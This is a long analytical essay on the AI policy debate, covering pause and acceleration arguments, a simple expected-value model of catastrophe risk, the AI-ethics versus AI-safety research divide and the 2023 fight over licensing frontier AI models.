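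The remaining dispute is whether anyone could enforce a halt. Andreessen warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who belong to neither camp, make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026. Inspectors can limit nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would have to license new models, restrict open weights, and even limit paid online access.

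Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for an input to AI that governments could control, as they control uranium to limit nuclear weapons, so views on chip policy depend heavily on how near people think superintelligence is. Those who want a slowdown usually propose verification to solve the problem of enforcing it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which accompanies a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, calls for a "trustless" deal between the United States and China, one that works even though neither government trusts the other. No such deal exists, so the approach is untested.

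### How a few percentage points reverse the policy

A small calculation shows how people who agree about the technology can want opposite laws. Suppose that success is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 20 and not building is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of building now is:

(1 − *p*) × 1 − 20*p* = 1 − 21*p*

Building is worthwhile only when *p* is below 1 in 21, about 4.8 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent gets an expected value of +0.58 and wants to go ahead, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent gets −3.2 and wants a ban.

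The values are invented, but changing them shows how the other two disputes affect the decision. If the loss from a catastrophe is *L*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *L*). A person who thinks a machine successor would preserve much of what matters might set *L* at 1 and build at any risk below 50 per cent. A person who counts all the generations that would never be born might set it at 1,000 and refuse at any risk above about 0.1 per cent.

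The value of not building depends on enforcement, because it is zero only if everyone else stops too. If a careless rival would build anyway, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, stopping is worth 1 − 6.3, or −5.3, which is worse than the −3.2 from building it yourself with a 20 per cent chance. So someone who is very afraid of catastrophe can still have a coherent reason to run an AI company, provided she is right that she is more careful than the rival and that the rival won't stop.

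The same formula leaves some room for agreement. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.21 whether you start from 2 per cent or 20. The optimist should therefore accept a safety rule that achieves this and has downsides worth less than 0.21, though she will need convincing that it works.

### Critics who reject the premise

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres regard the quarrel between accelerationists and extinction-risk advocates as a dispute within one family of ideologies. They call this family TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority). In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they trace the ideals behind artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth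 century. They argue that the eugenics movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in the effort to build AGI, and that the systems this effort produces harm marginalised people and concentrate power while its leaders use talk of "safety" to escape accountability.

Some of the history is hard to dispute. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. In 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s.

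Defenders reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. A machine that can escape its makers' control can do so whatever the people who predicted it believed about heredity. The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the label also obscures a left-wing tradition of futurism and treats a loose set of thinkers as something like a conspiracy. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The greater difficulty for a study of coalitions is that the bundle includes both people who want a halt and their opponents, who call a halt murder. Common ancestry explains why both groups take superintelligence seriously, but it can't explain their opposing policies.

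Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the ancestry the paper traces. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols can also be devised. Nobody can fully test a general system, because nobody can list everything it might do. A government that took this advice literally would stop much of the work that pause advocates want to stop.

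Narayanan and Kapoor reject the shared belief in superintelligence for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories needed decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late to be useful.

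"AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. The paper focuses instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have always gained through tools. It therefore compares AI with people who have AI to help them. It treats control as a matter of familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. It favours resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

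*AI is not normal technology* argues that the two Princeton researchers' picture of AI is deeply wrong but that their policy conclusions may be right. Its reasoning is that slowing our defences while adversaries improve their attacks is even more dangerous if AI is not normal. The two sides therefore come close to supporting the same policy.

### What the record of 2026 settles

The capability results of 2026 contradict predictions that AI would stall, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not made that prediction. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve, the best model scored below 1 per cent in March. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard test setup. Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents had jointly written in 2025 that such a rise was possible. The two sides disagreed about how much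 one can infer about useful work from a benchmark score.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about persuasion is more open to doubt. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This only partly tests the forecast, since people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted about an earlier experiment. Still, the finding weakens any reassurance the forecast gave about persuasion in general.

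Economic evidence has favoured them so far. In their May 2026 essay, they report that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about catastrophic risk, accepts their account of jobs: American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked vulnerable. This evidence is what we would expect if AI spreads slowly, but also if the upheaval comes later and all at once.

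AI that improves AI would be a better test of Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis, because they have acknowledged that it is more likely to be wrong if this happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. It added that AI could not yet design its own successor unaided and that this outcome was not inevitable. Code is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic was assessing itself. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The evidence does not refute the normal view, but it leaves less room for error than in 2025.

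### Two joint texts by opponents

In October 2024 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, wrote an article with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the free-market Mercatus Center. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor had just vetoed, and they still did. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they agreed on four measures:

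- A developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, though not how it achieved it. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
- Developers should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They should publish their safety cases, the arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with trade secrets removed. No regulator would have to approve them.
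- Employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks should have legal protection, with SB 1047's final wording as a starting point.

Optimists can accept this list because it stops nobody from building, and pessimists can accept it because it provides warning and evidence with which to argue for more. Ball and Kokotajlo predicted that many of the people who had fought over SB 1047 were "probably long-run allies". Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* later included both men in a growing coalition for transparency, along with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

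The second text brought together two groups that were further apart. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses humanity. At a workshop in July, members of that group and of Narayanan and Kapoor's spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) nevertheless explained why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini drafted an account of what the groups agreed on, which Asterisk published in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, "strong AGI" means systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply.

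| What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether that is likely |
| AI will soon saturate most existing benchmarks | How far the scores reflect real usefulness |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not come before then | When it will come |
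| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger soon follows |
| Alignment, making AI act as we intend, is unsolved | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| AI must not control critical systems today | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
| Transparency, audits and reporting help | None stated |
| Governments need more expertise on AI | None stated |
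| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret, rapid jump in capability would be dangerous | Whether real-world limits would prevent one |

The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their April estimates. The two sides' forecasts could therefore overlap until 2029 without anyone changing their view of the 2030s. The points that neither side disputes are nearly all about policy, and someone who doubts the other side's forecast can accept them without conceding much.

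No leading accelerationist signed either text, nor did anyone who, like Yudkowsky, demands a complete shutdown. Signing an essay is also much easier than defending a bill. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for independent safety research, which both groups had endorsed.

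## AI ethics and AI safety researchers, 2021 to 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasters and the Princeton researchers endorsed transparency without resolving their disagreement about when strong AGI would arrive. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) had already recommended this kind of agreement to two larger groups, AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. Many of the AI ethics critics are AI ethics researchers. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems reliable and under control, include many pause advocates and catastrophic-risk reformers. Many people in both fields have no public position on a halt.

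### Agreement without a shared reason

Stix and Maas borrowed Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example, because its drafters agreed on a list of rights but disagreed about where rights come from.

Stix and Maas think such an agreement makes sense only if the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because there is no time to argue it through. They believed AI policy met both conditions but admitted that others might dispute either judgement.

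They proposed four places to start: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, defences against disinformation, and limits on technology that secretly steers people's behaviour. Ethics and safety researchers could both support the last of these for different reasons. An ethics researcher might want the limits because companies already use software to manage workers and nudge customers, while a safety researcher might fear that a future government could use much stronger tools to entrench its own values permanently.

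The historical argument for unity between the two camps rests on three cases. A public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists opposed to missile defence kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Three chosen cases can't show that unity produced the results, but they illustrate the worry that policymakers will treat a divided field as a set of interest groups.

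Stix and Maas also concede several risks. The agreement may be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits. It may come too early and cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. Or it may settle on a principle so vague, such as "responsible AI development", that no one has to do anything, which they call the worst of both worlds. They propose agreeing on specific policies instead, such as a certification scheme with named tests. Exact wording would reduce the vagueness but also expose disagreements sooner, as the cloning coalition discovered when it had to decide about research embryos.

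Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the common contrast between near-term and long-term concerns poorly describes the real differences behind the split. Stix and Maas, who build on their work, list four questions on which researchers vary by degree: how capable the AI systems are, how soon their effects will come or how long they will last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For example, a researcher can worry about an extreme harm next year or a modest one that lasts for decades.

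### The pause letter and its critics

Relations were at their worst in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It accused them of running an "out-of-control race" without adequate planning. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, and the institute's page shows 31,810 signatures.

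The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of ever larger language models. Its authors objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

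The research institute that Gebru founded, DAIR (2023), published the four authors' joint reply on 31 March. They accused the letter of ignoring three things that were already happening:

- Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that profited a few firms.
- Synthetic media was spreading, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information.
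- A small number of people were gaining power, which made social inequality worse.

They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" made the products sound more capable than they were and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

The letter blamed the laboratories and did not accuse ethics researchers of ignoring anything, but others in the dispute have. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how some people dismiss ethics work as the product of "AI capability deniers" or as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. On this view, ethics researchers are so sure that present systems are overrated that they neglect what later ones may be able to do.

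The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wasn't asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. This may have reassured companies, but it was unlikely to satisfy the four authors, whose complaint was about those existing systems.

Even so, the two texts shared some policies. DAIR's reply endorsed the letter's call for watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media, which its own authors had proposed in 2021. They agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make the important decisions, but they didn't want to leave those decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money either. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. Both sides could have supported a labelling law, but the letter's main demand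 was a halt.

The institute moved a little towards its critics that October. *FLI Open Letters* lists a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice that asked for three American policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". The letter's title mentioned licensing, on which AI ethics critics were divided. Because Encode Justice was a campaign group, the letter also didn't show that the researchers who had quarrelled in March were now working together.

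### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) is an attempt to measure the divide. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that didn't belong. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

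They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking co-authors. In 83.1 per cent of the collaborations they counted, both authors belonged to the same field, and the other 16.9 per cent crossed between safety and ethics. Random pairing of the authors who worked purely in one field would put the same-field share at roughly 50 per cent, so researchers strongly favoured co-authors from their own field.

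The 83.1 per cent, however, probably covers only collaborations between authors whose papers matched one field's terms and not the other's. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, and the three percentages fit together exactly if the count leaves out authors whose papers matched both sets of terms. For each link between the fields, there would then be about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a field. The omitted authors make up 51 per cent of the network, though some of them may have used a term from the other field only once and so may not work across both fields.

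The study's best-known claim is that a few people hold the fields together. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, sat on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent sat on 88.1 per cent. (The paper's abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results concern authors.)

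When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent of authors still appeared in 52.9 per cent of the chains, and the top 5 per cent in 86.4 per cent. Prolific authors connect almost everyone in a network like this, whatever their subject. The study therefore gives better evidence of separation than of unusual dependence on a few bridging authors. The separation itself looks modest by another measure, since 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

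Co-authorship also misses researchers who read and use each other's work, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which safety researchers rely on heavily.

### The same problems in separate papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers are about. Their paper, first posted in March 2026 and later revised, covers 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They describe four ways in which researchers can deal with the other field, and counted the papers that fit each:

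- In radical confrontation, they try to discredit it (32 papers).
- In disengagement, they don't discuss its positions in any substance (95.4 per cent of papers).
- In compartmentalized coexistence, they acknowledge its concerns but keep to their own agenda (72 papers).
- In critical bridging, they state the disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together (59 papers).

A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The researchers also scored 272 papers themselves. At first, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's on engagement and less on combination. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure isn't a fully independent check of the model's scoring.

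The 95.4 per cent also includes papers that simply never mention the other field, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal. A researcher who tests whether a robot copes with unfamiliar surroundings may have no reason to discuss hiring bias. The smaller categories, confrontation and bridging, are more informative. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48 per cent, against 0.34 per cent in safety), while bridging was more common in safety papers (2.14 per cent, against 1.19 per cent in ethics).

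To find shared subjects, one of the researchers labelled each paper from its title and abstract, using up to three categories from a combined list of risks and remedies. Nobody independently checked these labels. The main overlaps look like this:

| Shared problem or remedy | What AI ethics researchers emphasise | What AI safety researchers emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Systems nobody can explain | Explanations that affected people can act on | Understanding and controlling a model's inner workings |
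| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and dangerous capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright and abusive material | What models memorise and can do |
| Learning human values | Drawing out the views of diverse groups | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback |
| Audits and documentation | Bias tests and public descriptions of models and data | Safety cases and risk assessments |

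The two fields overlapped most often on human values. About 31 per cent of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. These bridging papers typically discussed a safety method for training a model on human preferences and whose preferences it should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of disengaged papers.

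The ethics papers that raised public oversight were more often confrontational than bridging. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discussed the knowledge and legal authority that oversight needs, including audits, compared with only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from safety also discussed them. Some of the ethics researchers most interested in public oversight are therefore criticizing a field that might support it.

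Researchers seem to agree more in surveys than in their published work. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 about the use of research with human subjects. Technical, social and governance researchers gave similar severity ratings to four dangers, including human extinction. Yet technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than the other two groups did. The team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so people who avoid the other field were less likely to take part.

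### The case against bridging

One objection is that separation is useful. Two groups with different assumptions may notice different problems, and a forced synthesis could lead both to drop the questions that only one of them asks. Ethics researchers involve affected people in designing systems, which safety researchers almost never do, while safety researchers do most of the work on the inner mechanisms of models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept this and limit their proposal to shared problems, without trying to merge the communities or their philosophies. Stix and Maas didn't want a merger either. This limit answers the objection well for research, where people can write one paper together and the next separately. It works less well in politics, where allies have to agree on a single text and decide which demand goes first.

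Critics also fear that one agenda will absorb the other. For example, a safety laboratory could mention fairness in its reports without changing how it works. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a study look valid. Roytburg and Miller suggest a joint benchmark that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Such a test would make it harder to substitute one goal for the other. It would also expose conflicts between them, because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, methods that reduce toxic language have sometimes made models more biased against marginalised groups. Someone would still have to decide how much of one harm to accept to reduce the other.

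The objection about money is harder to answer. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at the conference "the safety groups have money and presence". Research costs widen the gap. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000. If safety funders pay for most of the joint work, they can choose its questions without having to persuade anyone.

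Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for "funding-neutral spaces" but don't say who would pay for them. They also concede that funding and lobbying, which they didn't study, may be the main causes of confrontation. Roytburg and Miller want panels drawn from both fields to review joint work. This would give ethics researchers some say in what counts as good research but not in which projects get money. Bo and colleagues go further and ask governments, foundations and companies to budget for the higher cost of studying people. One of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen promising signs that funders were starting to include social research.

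## The opposition to licensing frontier AI, 2023

Within weeks of attacking the pause letter, AI ethics critics agreed with venture capitalists in opposing licenses for powerful AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to require them, and both groups suspected that the leading companies would end up writing the terms.

### What a licence would have required

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that developers of AI beyond a set level of capability should need a licence from a new federal agency, which could also revoke it, according to Brookings. The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal.

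In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* how a licensing system could work. The 24 contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and did not necessarily endorse every claim. They worried that a model might have unexpected dangerous abilities, that its developer couldn't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that the same abilities would soon spread to other developers' models.

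Under their plan a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely. It would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and for whether it reliably did what its developer intended. Outside experts would test it too. The safety standards behind the licence might then work like this:

- If the tests made severe risks look extremely unlikely, the developer could release the model without further restrictions from the frontier rules.
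- If they found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months and limit who could obtain its weights.
- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would add safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
- If nobody could reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer would keep the model back, guard it against theft and consider deleting it.

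Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to develop a model. Before training began, a company would have to show that it had assessed the risks and could protect the model from theft. They thought a deployment licence alone might come too late, because thieves can take an unreleased model and companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

They thought licensing could burden the developers of 2023's systems more than the danger justified, so they reserved it for models that might cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules couldn't control. They also thought governments would need agreed standards, good tests and expert staff before they started licensing.

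On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for a law under which an independent body would license AI developers (Inside Privacy, 2023). The body could audit companies, and people could sue over breaches of privacy or civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The senators also wanted to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) also lists limits on technology exports to adversaries. This was a broader bargain than Altman's because it offered something to security hawks, civil rights advocates and populists who wanted to take technology companies to court.

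### Fixed costs and friendly regulators

In his June 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen cast people who sincerely feared AI as Yandle's Baptists. The bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation kept competitors out. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger. Small American banks had been disappearing since the 1980s, however, which weakens the example. The following month, in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), Andreessen said that AI companies would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to get past the regulatory barrier.

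The cost argument doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. If a licence application cost $5 million, it would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) added that large companies can influence the requirements, and that a regulator for a general-purpose technology could interfere in nearly every part of the economy.

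Supporters answered that small companies wouldn't need a licence. OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had supervised. They also conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. A threshold would exempt a startup with a $10 million model, but the startup would need a licence as soon as it tried to catch up with OpenAI.

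The other reply was that society already licenses dangerous things. Drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate even to test them, and laboratories that hold certain lethal pathogens must register and accept inspections. Nuclear power is the closest match to the two-stage proposal, because American plants traditionally needed a permit to build and a separate licence to operate. Anderljung and colleagues also cited polls in which 52 per cent of Americans in January 2022 and 70 per cent in April 2023 supported approval before release for certain AI systems.

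These precedents don't all help the supporters of licensing. Andreessen's manifesto treats the obstruction of nuclear power as a disaster. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration depended too much on industry, letting Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a historian of American drug regulation, examined the drug precedent with Carson Ezell. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?*, defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a licence that depends on them. They found that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill's composition stays the same after approval, whereas a company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and its customers can alter it further. They are also less sure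 than a drug regulator would be about which harms to test for, though they expect better tests to reduce the difficulty.

### Models that anyone can alter

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, reviewed the proposal for Anderljung and colleagues, who thank him in their paper. He then turned his criticism into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). It starts from the fact that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator can at most approve a service like ChatGPT, where customers send requests to a model that stays under the company's control.

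A licence that required safety guarantees would in practice ban open weights at the frontier. Anyone could retrain a published model for a purpose the regulator had forbidden, even if its developers had trained it in exactly the same way as an approved commercial model. Howard thought this would leave the full models with a few companies, and with whoever managed to steal or copy them, while everyone else used restricted versions.

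If AI progress stalled, he wrote, licensing would be unnecessary and might allow some regulatory capture, but "we can live with it". He worried more that if AI became the most powerful technology in history, a licensing board would decide who was allowed to build it. He wanted wide access so that more people could find threats and defend against them, and he thought there was time to learn before legislating.

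Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The Anderljung paper replies that companies use models before release, so a rule that applies only after publication would miss some of the danger. A company can also restrict a service when it discovers a new danger, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

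Whether wide access makes people safer probably depends on the threat. A software company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can release a fix the same day, but a laboratory that learns of a new pathogen may need months to make a vaccine and longer to get it to people. Howard's answer was to protect sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He admitted this could be a big job, but thought it smaller than policing all the world's computers.

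### Critics who distrusted the companies

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that licensing could work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023, they pointed out that malicious developers could ignore the law. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but as training gets cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller users.

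They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. At the hourly prices they give, the cost ranges from about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the estimate holds only for a buyer who gets a good price. Even the higher figure is small for a government or a large company. They also noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Howard put the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 at around $100 million. If that cost fell at the same rate, it would reach $1 million in about eight and a half years.

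Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a threshold would gain a few years at most. A supporter of the threshold could agree and still think it worthwhile, provided governments used the time to build defences. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, wanted DNA companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The pair's second objection was that licensing would make society depend on too few models. A flaw in one model would expose every application built on it, and a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same system. The few developers would also set the limits of acceptable speech, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

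This objection and the first could both be partly true, because honest startups would obey a licensing rule that criminals and hostile states ignored. The objections would conflict if licensing stopped nobody from training models, since it could then hardly leave the market to a handful of companies. Supporters of licensing have to show that the reduction in dangerous models is worth the loss of competition from the honest startups, which is difficult to estimate in advance.

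The AI Now Institute complained about who would write and check the rules. In August 2023 it published a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance" with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The groups warned that complicated systems built around audits tend to strengthen the largest companies, especially if those companies audit themselves or hire the auditors. They preferred that governments enforce existing laws at once, ban some practices outright and make companies prove at each stage that their systems weren't harmful.

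Anderljung and colleagues, who supported licensing, answered part of this objection. They wanted ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to help set the standards, and government to hire its own experts. But the companies would still have the models, the data and most of the people who understood them.

### A joint statement and its limits

The broadest group of these critics came together in October 2023, when 1,821 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. Amba Kak of AI Now, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Narayanan, and the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation also signed. The signatories rejected the idea that only tight, proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm, and warned that rushing into the wrong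 kind of regulation could concentrate power.

The statement never mentioned licensing and did not say which regulation would be right. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed even about how developers should release open models. Leaving these questions open made the statement easier to sign but gave legislators little to put in a bill.

Some critics of licensing didn't oppose a new regulator. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, supported the general idea of an AI agency but objected to "golden ticket" licences for large developers, as Mehlman and Perault recount. He thought big companies would have the most influence in the agency's proceedings. The table shows how little the critics' alternatives had in common.

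| Opponent | How capture would happen | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Compliance costs would keep newcomers out | No new rules on building models; existing law for crimes committed with them |
| Howard | A licensing board would decide who could build | Liability for harmful uses; disclosure when AI controls sensitive infrastructure |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Companies would dismiss outside critics as uninformed | Development and testing by a wider range of companies, academics and non-profits |
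| AI Now | Industry would shape or carry out its own audits | Enforcement of existing law, outright bans, proof of safety from companies |
| Open Markets Institute | Large companies would turn wealth into influence | Antitrust action |
| Wheeler | Companies would dominate the agency's proceedings | An agency that did not grant such licences |

Even the entries that seem similar conflict with each other. Andreessen wanted to use existing law against criminals who misuse AI, while AI Now also wanted to use it against the companies that sell AI. Howard would hold the person who misuses a tool responsible, but usually not its maker, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue the maker.

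AI Now's demand that companies prove their systems safe could be stricter than the licence Altman had proposed. In 2024 the institute published a study of what AI regulators could learn from the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they are sold. AI Now objected to the industry's influence over the rules, so it might have supported a licence that the industry had no part in designing. Andreessen would presumably have fought such a licence harder than he fought Altman's.

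### From permission to disclosure

The opponents' differences soon became clear. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The order didn't require them to ask permission. Andreessen Horowitz still sent Biden a letter of protest, and its partner Martin Casado argued that reporting would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, signed both this letter and the Mozilla statement, even though the Mozilla statement had called for more public scrutiny and for helping regulators to "monitor large scale AI systems".

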